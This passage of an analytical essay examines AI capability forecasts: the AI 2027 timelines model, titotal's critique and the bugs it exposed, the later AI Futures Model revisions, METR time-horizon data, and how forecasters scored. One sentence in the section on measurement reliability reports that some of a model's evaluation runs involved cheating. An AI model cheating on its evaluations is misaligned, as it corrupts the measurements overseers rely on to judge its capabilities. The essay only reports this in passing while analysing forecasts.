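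His elasticity test could also miss the kind of takeoff that GATE describes. The elasticity between tasks in GATE is well below one throughout, but growth still accelerates because AI keeps taking over more tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds a similar result in a different model, where output becomes infinite at a finite date even though capital and labor can be poor substitutes at any fixed level of automation. An economist who measured a low elasticity today would learn that the tasks still done by humans limit output, but not how long humans will keep doing them.

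## The AI 2027 timelines model and the errors found in it

In GATE, the date of full automation depends on how much computation the world buys. *AI 2027* instead starts from METR's time horizons and estimates when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI must also be cheap enough that 5 percent of the company's computing budget can run 30 times as many copies as the company has research engineers.

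Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Nikola Jurkovic of Harvard, then a part-time intern at METR, published the model and its code with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic 2025) describes two forecasting methods. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both.

### Extending the time horizon trend

The simpler method extends METR's trend until AI reaches the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. It uses the 80 percent horizon, which is stricter and much shorter than METR's headline 50 percent horizon. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes.

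Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about a month and a half of work. Lifland's best guess was ten years, though he considered anything from one month to 1,200 years plausible. He guessed so high because real projects give poorer feedback than METR's tasks, and because the people METR timed were not the best engineers and did not know the code beforehand.

METR found that horizons doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months. They gave a 40 to 45 percent chance that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. They gave a 45 to 50 percent chance that the doubling time would stay constant and a 10 percent chance that it would lengthen. The method then adds about four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about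 one because companies have better models than they release.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method. It starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks from METR. The forecasters then estimated how long AI would need to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates. The table gives the median for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

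| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
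| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's total is about twice the others. Most of the difference comes from gaps for which the forecasters had little data, such as working without feedback.

### The research speedup and the results

Both methods give a time in months at the 2024 pace of progress, which the simulation then shortens because AI speeds up the research. Lifland estimated that AI already made software progress about 1.1 times as fast and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. Jurkovic's estimate for superhuman coders was 5.5. In the model, half of all progress comes from software and half from computation, which AI does not speed up. With Lifland's figures, overall progress is therefore (8.5 + 1) / 2, or 4.75, times as fast as in 2024 once superhuman coders arrive.

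The table shows each median, with the middle 80 percent of outcomes in parentheses.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | No forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

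The simulation assumes no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The forecasters accounted for these possibilities only in the bottom row, using their judgment. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, which explains FutureSearch's view, attributes a delay of about a year to possible government intervention, setbacks at the leading companies, and companies' other priorities.

In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, earlier than any of these overall medians. According to the current website, 2027 was the most likely single year at the time of publication. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to write what it thought most likely, and that people could debate whether that meant the median or the mode.

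### Infinity in 45 months

titotal's main target was the faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, the total time is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + …

This is a geometric series, and its first *n* terms add up to

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks toward zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits between April 2025 and January 2029. Solving for the horizon after *t* months gives

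horizon = starting horizon × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58).

The starting horizon only multiplies the result, so the date when the result becomes infinite depends on just the 4.5 months and the 10 percent. After 45 months the term in parentheses is negative and the formula breaks down. When titotal entered 2030, the formula gave a complex number.

The simulation stops once AI reaches the required horizon, before the curve becomes infinite, but the approach to infinity still strongly affects the dates before that point. The table gives the months needed to go from a 15-minute horizon to each forecaster's required horizon, without the research speedup.

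| Time saved on each doubling | Jurkovic: 1.5 months of work | Lifland: 10 years of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's requirement is more than 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference shifts the forecast by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months on the 10 percent curve.

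The April simulation sampled the 4.5-month figure from a range but kept the 10 percent figure fixed in every run that followed this curve. titotal considered this a serious omission. Lifland gave the 10 percent figure a range in an update that May, but his median date moved by only one month. Higher and lower values partly cancel out in a median, and more than half the runs did not use the curve.

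### Fifteen nanoseconds

A Reddit user tested the model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, so AI starting from 15 nanoseconds would need about 36 more doublings than AI starting from 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months each, the extra doublings would take more than 13 years, but on the 10 percent curve they delay Jurkovic's milestone by only 15 months. The runs using that curve presumably kept the peak in 2026, while the other runs moved the median.

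In December, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They agree that the date when the modeled horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon. But they argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. On this reasoning, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

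This answers the test, since nobody believes that a far weaker AI would improve at the 2025 pace. But it assumes that doublings become easier at a steady rate as horizons lengthen, and METR's own tasks do not show that. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

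The same finding weakens one of the forecasters' reasons for choosing the curve, which was that growth had sped up since 2024. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50 percent horizon rose from roughly 4 minutes in early 2024 to between 15 and 30 minutes late that year. Some of the speedup may reflect which tasks fell in that range.

### The arguments for faster-than-exponential growth

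Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one day to two. They added in a footnote that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that shorter delays support the opposite conclusion. If developers held older models longer before release, they finished them earlier than the chart shows, so progress took longer than it appears. Lifland agreed and marked the argument as mistaken.

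METR's data gave the curve little support at the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which, like the curve, reaches infinity.

Lifland and Kokotajlo now say they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above 45 percent. They argue that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures horizons by how long tasks take people. To reach an infinite horizon with a finite amount of computation, growth must at some point outpace any exponential. They add that very long tasks all depend on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so AI should improve at them together.

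titotal rejected the idea of infinite horizons, arguing that a person with unlimited time could accomplish a great deal. The critique originally said that an AI able to do thousand-year tasks would be a superintelligence. titotal withdrew this after readers noted that some existing software has taken a thousand person-years to build.

Even if Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that growth must eventually speed up, their argument does not show when. Lifland expects substantial acceleration at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at the formula, he found the formula too aggressive at short horizons. He and his colleagues kept the formula for their successor model because they found no better one that was equally simple.

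### The backcast and the bug

titotal also ran the research speedup backwards. With Jurkovic's settings, the multiplier on software progress fell to about 0.6 in 2022. Measured against research without AI, that would mean AI tools were then slowing software progress by 40 percent. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made it 3 to 30 percent faster between 2022 and 2024.

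titotal blamed an unjustified equation. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the code did not match the equation Lifland had intended. If *p* is the fraction of the distance to superhuman coders that AI has covered, the two versions are

as coded: 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^*p*

as intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^*p*.

| Fraction of the distance covered | Multiplier as coded | Multiplier as intended |
|---|---|---|
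| −0.25 (before the start) | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The correct and incorrect versions agree at the start and the end, so checking those values would not have revealed the error. Halfway through, the error makes overall progress about 2 times as fast as in 2024 instead of 1.4 times. Correcting it made the median date for superhuman coders about nine months later.

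Cole and Curnow's backward runs had cast doubt on the MIT models in general, while titotal's led to the discovery of a specific bug that had affected the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit they had not run their model backward before publishing and say they would have caught the bug if they had. With the bug fixed, the 10 percent curve fits past horizons much better, which they attribute largely to luck.

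Lifland also found a mistake in his reasoning about the cost and speed gap. Correct reasoning from the same data would have given 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the source, instead of 6.9 months. No sensitivity analysis would have found the mistake, because it was in how he arrived at the number.

### A fit the code never used and a graph the model never drew

For the benchmarks and gaps method, the write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicted that AI would match the best human score in 2026. But titotal found that the code never used this fit and instead drew the date from a range that each forecaster had chosen. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

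The fit also depended on the forecasters' guess that scores would level off at about 2.0, above the 1.5 they took as the best human's level. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve was already near its maximum at the scores of early 2025, implying that AI would never match the best human. titotal did not believe this either, because early data cannot show where an S-curve will flatten.

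titotal at first said the write-up had left out the date range altogether and called this a falsehood, then found the range in a table, apologized and withdrew the charge. But titotal maintained that readers would think the fit had gone into the simulation. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the table showed different figures for different forecasters, which a single fit could not have produced. They added a clarification, largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, and blamed it on lack of time.

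The scenario's website also showed a curve of rising time horizons, captioned as if each doubling got 15 percent easier rather than 10. The curve did not come from any run of the model, and Lifland told titotal that it was only "meant to give a rough sense". The chart gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest models in METR's data.

Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that the code for this curve was also wrong, which made the curve rise too steeply in 2025. They apologized and published a version of the chart that includes real model runs, but they think titotal exaggerated the damage. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another co-author of the scenario, had cited new AI results that fell on the curve as support for their forecast. The model's own runs were lower in 2025, so the same results would have looked like stronger support if the chart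 had shown those runs.

### Curves that fit the same past

Fixing these errors would not have settled which curve to use. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data, and they matched it about equally well. One was the model's faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4 percent less time than the last, so the horizon reaches infinity after 4.6 years. The other speeds up gradually and gives a horizon of a few months in 2030.

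titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data to trust, and endorsed none of them. The table shows when each one reaches the forecasters' required horizons.

| Assumption | Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Lifland: 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The published 10% curve, with research speedup | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
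| Gradual acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their blog. The mid-2026 dates have passed, and no public model has a time horizon anywhere near a month and a half of work.

### What the forecasters changed

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for good criticism. It gave $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, whose suggestions led to Lifland's May 2025 update. That update moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time horizon extension model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks and gaps model.

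The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, which shifted the simpler method's forecast by 13 months. The April version moved the research multiplier from its starting value to its final value without calculating how much research each further improvement would take. The update used Davidson's assumption that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. As with technical progress in World3, changing the equations had a larger effect than widening a parameter's range.

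Lifland also stopped assigning a single probability at the start to the faster-than-exponential curve. Some runs now begin with that curve, and others switch to it when time horizons get longer. titotal thought this version was even less justified.

With these changes and the bug fix, the median for time horizon extension is November 2029. The probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo still regard their arrival by then as a serious possibility and think the model's main message still holds. The revised estimate does support the message that 2027 was possible, but not the method's earlier result that it was more likely than not.

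### Are stated guesses better than hidden ones?

titotal's broader objection was that people should not base major decisions on a model with neither a strong theory nor a good record of matching data. Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that everyone relies on some estimate anyway. A student who ignores AI when deciding whether to spend years in law school is implicitly assuming that highly capable AI is far away. They wrote that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Leaving out a factor because nobody has measured it would only mean adjusting for it privately afterwards.

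Forrester and OTA had defended global models in similar terms. Publishing the code let Johnson, titotal and a Reddit user find problems that a bare statement of "probably around 2028" would have hidden. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader recalls running the code with the probability of the 10 percent curve set to almost zero.

But this defense covers only the guesses that the forecasters stated. Several of titotal's findings were places where the write-up didn't match the calculation, such as the unused fit and the substitute graph. Even a careful reader would have misunderstood where the dates came from. The write-up also had no prominent warning until December 2025, when the team added that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

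### The curve and METR's later measurements

The table compares METR's 80 percent horizons, in minutes, with three extrapolations that start from 15 minutes in April 2025 and leave out the research speedup. METR's 95 percent ranges are in parentheses. The GPT-5 figure comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the other METR figures come from METR's data as Metavert lists them.

| Model | Measured | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | 10% curve |
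|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25 | 22 | 28 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 49 (21 to 105) | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 90 (52 to 159) | 40 | 70 | 78 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, April 2026 | 186 (96 to 402) | 49 | 95 | 115 |

METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fall within the earlier uncertainty ranges. The measurements support the forecasters' choice of a doubling time well below seven months, but they do not show whether doublings are getting shorter. The last two columns differ by much less than the uncertainty in each measurement.

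The published graph was much less accurate. It showed an 80 percent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 66 minutes. GPT-5.2's 50 percent horizon was 5.9 hours, so anyone who confused the two measures would have thought the graph too cautious. One commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential model, but the commenter was judging the graph. The 10 percent curve itself gives about 65 minutes for the end of 2025.

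The growth rate is also more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's estimate of the 50 percent horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

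A forecast without the 10 percent curve has also done fairly well. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, extended the 50 percent trend, allowed for somewhat faster recent growth, and predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. In November the figure was up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks.

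The November estimate by Kinniment and colleagues, a doubling every 3.6 months, does not settle the question either, because both the 10 percent curve and a constant doubling time give that average from April 2025 to November 2026. The difference between them will grow in 2027. On the 10 percent curve, horizons are doubling every 1.3 months by December 2027, and the 80 percent horizon is nearly 900 hours. To check that, METR would need tasks that take people five months or more, but only 5 of the 228 tasks in its 2026 set took 16 hours or longer.

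## The AI Futures Model and its revised forecasts, December 2025 to November 2026

In December 2025, the month Lifland and Kokotajlo answered titotal, the AI Futures Project replaced the model titotal had criticized with the AI Futures Model, which forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. By November 2026, the team had moved its forecasts earlier by more than that delay. In its latest update, all six authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a harder milestone than automated coding, in 2027.

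The table gives the median dates of the two forecasters who took part throughout. Kokotajlo's first date, from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, is for an intelligence explosion, while Lifland's is for a superhuman coder.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion or superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | 2032 |
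| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

A company with a SAR also no longer needs human coders, so the last row implies that in under three months Lifland moved his AC date at least two years earlier.

### Three stages of automation

The model's first stage predicts when an AC will arrive. Like the old model, it extends METR's time horizons until they reach the length the forecaster thinks an AC needs, but it makes horizons depend on effective compute rather than calendar time. Horizons therefore lengthen more slowly if chips, investment or hiring grow more slowly, and faster if AI speeds up research or if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

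The second stage, from AC to SAR, concerns what the modelers call "research taste", the judgment used to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but it still has a limited number of computers to run them on. Better judgment makes each experiment more useful. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's judgment is when coding becomes automatic and how quickly it improves.

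In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The modelers ask whether better judgment alone, without more computers, would make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. As with *r* in the software models, this depends on whether AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, so if the first took six months, five would take 45 months. With the settings behind *AI 2027*, each doubling takes about 70 percent as long as the last, and five would take 17 months. Doublings get faster in 38 percent of the new model's simulations, and 17 percent of all simulations are at least as aggressive as the old settings.

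AI Futures says that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR measured the time horizons. The modelers estimated how fast research judgment improves from indirect evidence, namely how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tests. They had to guess the time horizon an AC needs, and Kokotajlo wondered whether a month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years.

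They also guessed how much easier each doubling becomes. When Kokotajlo removed that assumption and kept his other settings, his AC date moved five years later, to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the recent pace, he got 2030.

### Why the December model gave later dates

The modelers traced the delay by comparing single runs of the old and new models at Lifland's median settings. The old model's run reached a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one's in December 2031. (The gap is 3.25 years if the old model's horizons grow at a constant exponential rate.)

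| Change | Delay in years | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent horizons grew more slowly than the old settings predicted | 0.6 | Data |
| Other revised parameters | 0.4 | Mostly judgment |
| AI helps research less before it fully automates coding | 2 | Structure |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 | Projection |
| Experiments need computation as well as labor | 1 | Structure |

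New measurements account for about an eighth of the five-year shift in the forecast. Most of the rest came from corrections to the model's equations, including its treatment of diminishing returns and the bug that titotal's backcast had exposed. The modelers compared only 80 percent horizons, which left out a strong 50 percent result for Claude Opus 4.5.

The forecasters' own views changed less than the model's forecasts did. Lifland had put his own date later than the old model's, and he did the same with the new one, moving its median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's intuition was that an AC was at most five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He wrote that he would move his dates earlier if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, or if horizons kept lengthening at the current pace.

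### April and August 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They cited METR's enlarged task set and results for three new models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar change of mind by another forecaster after several models in a row exceeded expectations.

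Kokotajlo also cut the 80 percent horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A rough calculation can separate the effect of this judgment from that of the measured change in doubling time. Suppose horizons start at one hour and double at a constant rate. Three working years, or 6,000 hours, is 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one, a saving of 19 months. Lowering the requirement to one year, or 2,000 hours, saves another 6. In the full model, where doublings speed up, his median moved by about a year and a half.

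By August the team wanted to rely less on time horizons, partly because nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an AC. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement. One extends AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extends "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

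months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. These estimates imply that an AC would arrive in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months, in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
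|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

None of these alternatives is far-fetched. The 1.04 is the low end of the range in a METR study, which METR thought was biased downward because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The 3.5 months comes from Anthropic's surveys, after an adjustment for an unusually strong model. The 32 is the median from the full AI Futures Model.

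All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the methods use the same projections of computing power and staff. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that its forecasters might have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results.

The methods agreed, but forecasters using the same model reached different medians for AC: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's middle 80 percent of outcomes ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

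The August update also redefined the forecast dates, which now assume that AI will advance as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had already excluded them. Another change made takeoff somewhat slower by including the time it takes to train a new system, the delay that Ord had raised as an obstacle to infinite growth.

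### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The November revision came mainly from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. ifeng's Chinese report *Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind* (2026) gives the growth as about 29 points a year, up from about 15.

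Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been understated or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. From this, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. If the true overall speedup is 1.4, the same formula gives 1.3, which is consistent with METR's lower estimates.

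Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure. According to ifeng, METR concluded that changes in the growth of training computation did not explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the specific evidence. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double the overall pace of progress. If better algorithms and more training computation contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. If algorithmic progress depends equally on labor and experiments, and the supply of computers stays fixed, tripling its pace takes nine times the labor. Cotra allowed for uncertainty and got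 a range of four to nine, then raised it to about ten because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, which fits but is weak support. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people have difficulty judging their own speed. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the November report or see the redacted parts.

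Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a constant rate with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration appears once METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress. Both companies' results could be accurate. Anthropic may have better coding models or use them more, and the AI Futures Model forecasts only the leading company, so a speedup at one company is enough to bring the model's milestones forward. But if Google DeepMind saw no significant speedup with similar tools, factors other than AI may explain more of Anthropic's speedup. METR thinks such factors probably influenced the early part of that speedup, in late 2025.

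DeepMind's position then seemed to change. In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The Arabic edition of Morris's Financial Times interview (2026) carried the headline claim that DeepMind's models were improving themselves. Kavukcuoglu's remark is an executive's judgment and does not by itself refute the October report.

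### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted a SAR in 2027, barring a substantial, deliberate slowdown in AI development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They acknowledged that the evidence had been unlikely under their model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the August version had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

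They therefore combined several simple extrapolations with a filtered version of the model that kept only the simulations matching the new estimate.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research judgment in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
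| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The dates agree closely, but most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would shift their dates together. The filtered date moved later when the forecasters also required runs to match their estimate of a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

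Filtering on 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as a known fact. Suppose, for illustration, that the model had given a 4 percent chance to a speedup of 1.7 and a 60 percent chance to one of about 1.2, and that METR's evidence is five times as likely if the true figure is 1.7 than if it is 1.2. The odds of 1.7 against 1.2 are then 4 × 5 to 60, or one to three, so the lower figure is still more probable. A forecaster who still expects a SAR in 2027 must trust METR's evidence, or the simple extrapolations, much more than the model. That may be sensible, but it means the November revision was a change of judgment as well as a response to data.

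The December model gave later dates than the old one, and the largest single reason was that it projected AI would help research less before full automation. METR's finding suggests that the model reduced this help too much. The old model had overstated the help, but its dates now look closer than the December model's to the forecasters' current view. Lifland and colleagues have considered several explanations for the December model's error but call their analysis highly preliminary.

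### How the forecasts have scored

The team has also checked its *AI 2027* scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent, and the August update gave 70 to 90 percent.

These percentages depend on how the graders combine different kinds of predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, they had predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised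 February's 65 percent to 75 percent.

The weakest result was for uplift, AI's contribution to research speed. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, uplift was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted, and that benchmarks and data centers had pulled up the average. The *AI 2027* side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November, new evidence had led the team to conclude that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario, making it the scenario's biggest underestimate, although nobody had measured uplift well at either date.

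The team has done well compared with other forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had been the most pessimistic about AI progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

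| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
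| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd explained that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. His list consists mostly of benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

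### Honest updating or a loose model

The AI Futures team revised its forecasts on a regular schedule as the evidence changed, as forecasters should, and Kokotajlo had said in advance which results would change his mind. The team moved its dates later when it found errors, although later dates made its famous scenario look worse. In November it published the odds its model had given to the result that surprised the team. The AI Futures Model did constrain the team's beliefs about the speedup, because no result would have been surprising under a model that could accommodate any result.

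The model constrained the team's beliefs about dates much less. The same equations supported medians more than two years apart in August, and the choice between two curve shapes moved Kokotajlo's date by five years. When strong evidence arrived, the team set aside more than 96 percent of the simulations and relied partly on methods that do not use the model. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong had asked whether big swings in the forecast would be visible far in advance or could happen suddenly, and the largest one took less than three months.

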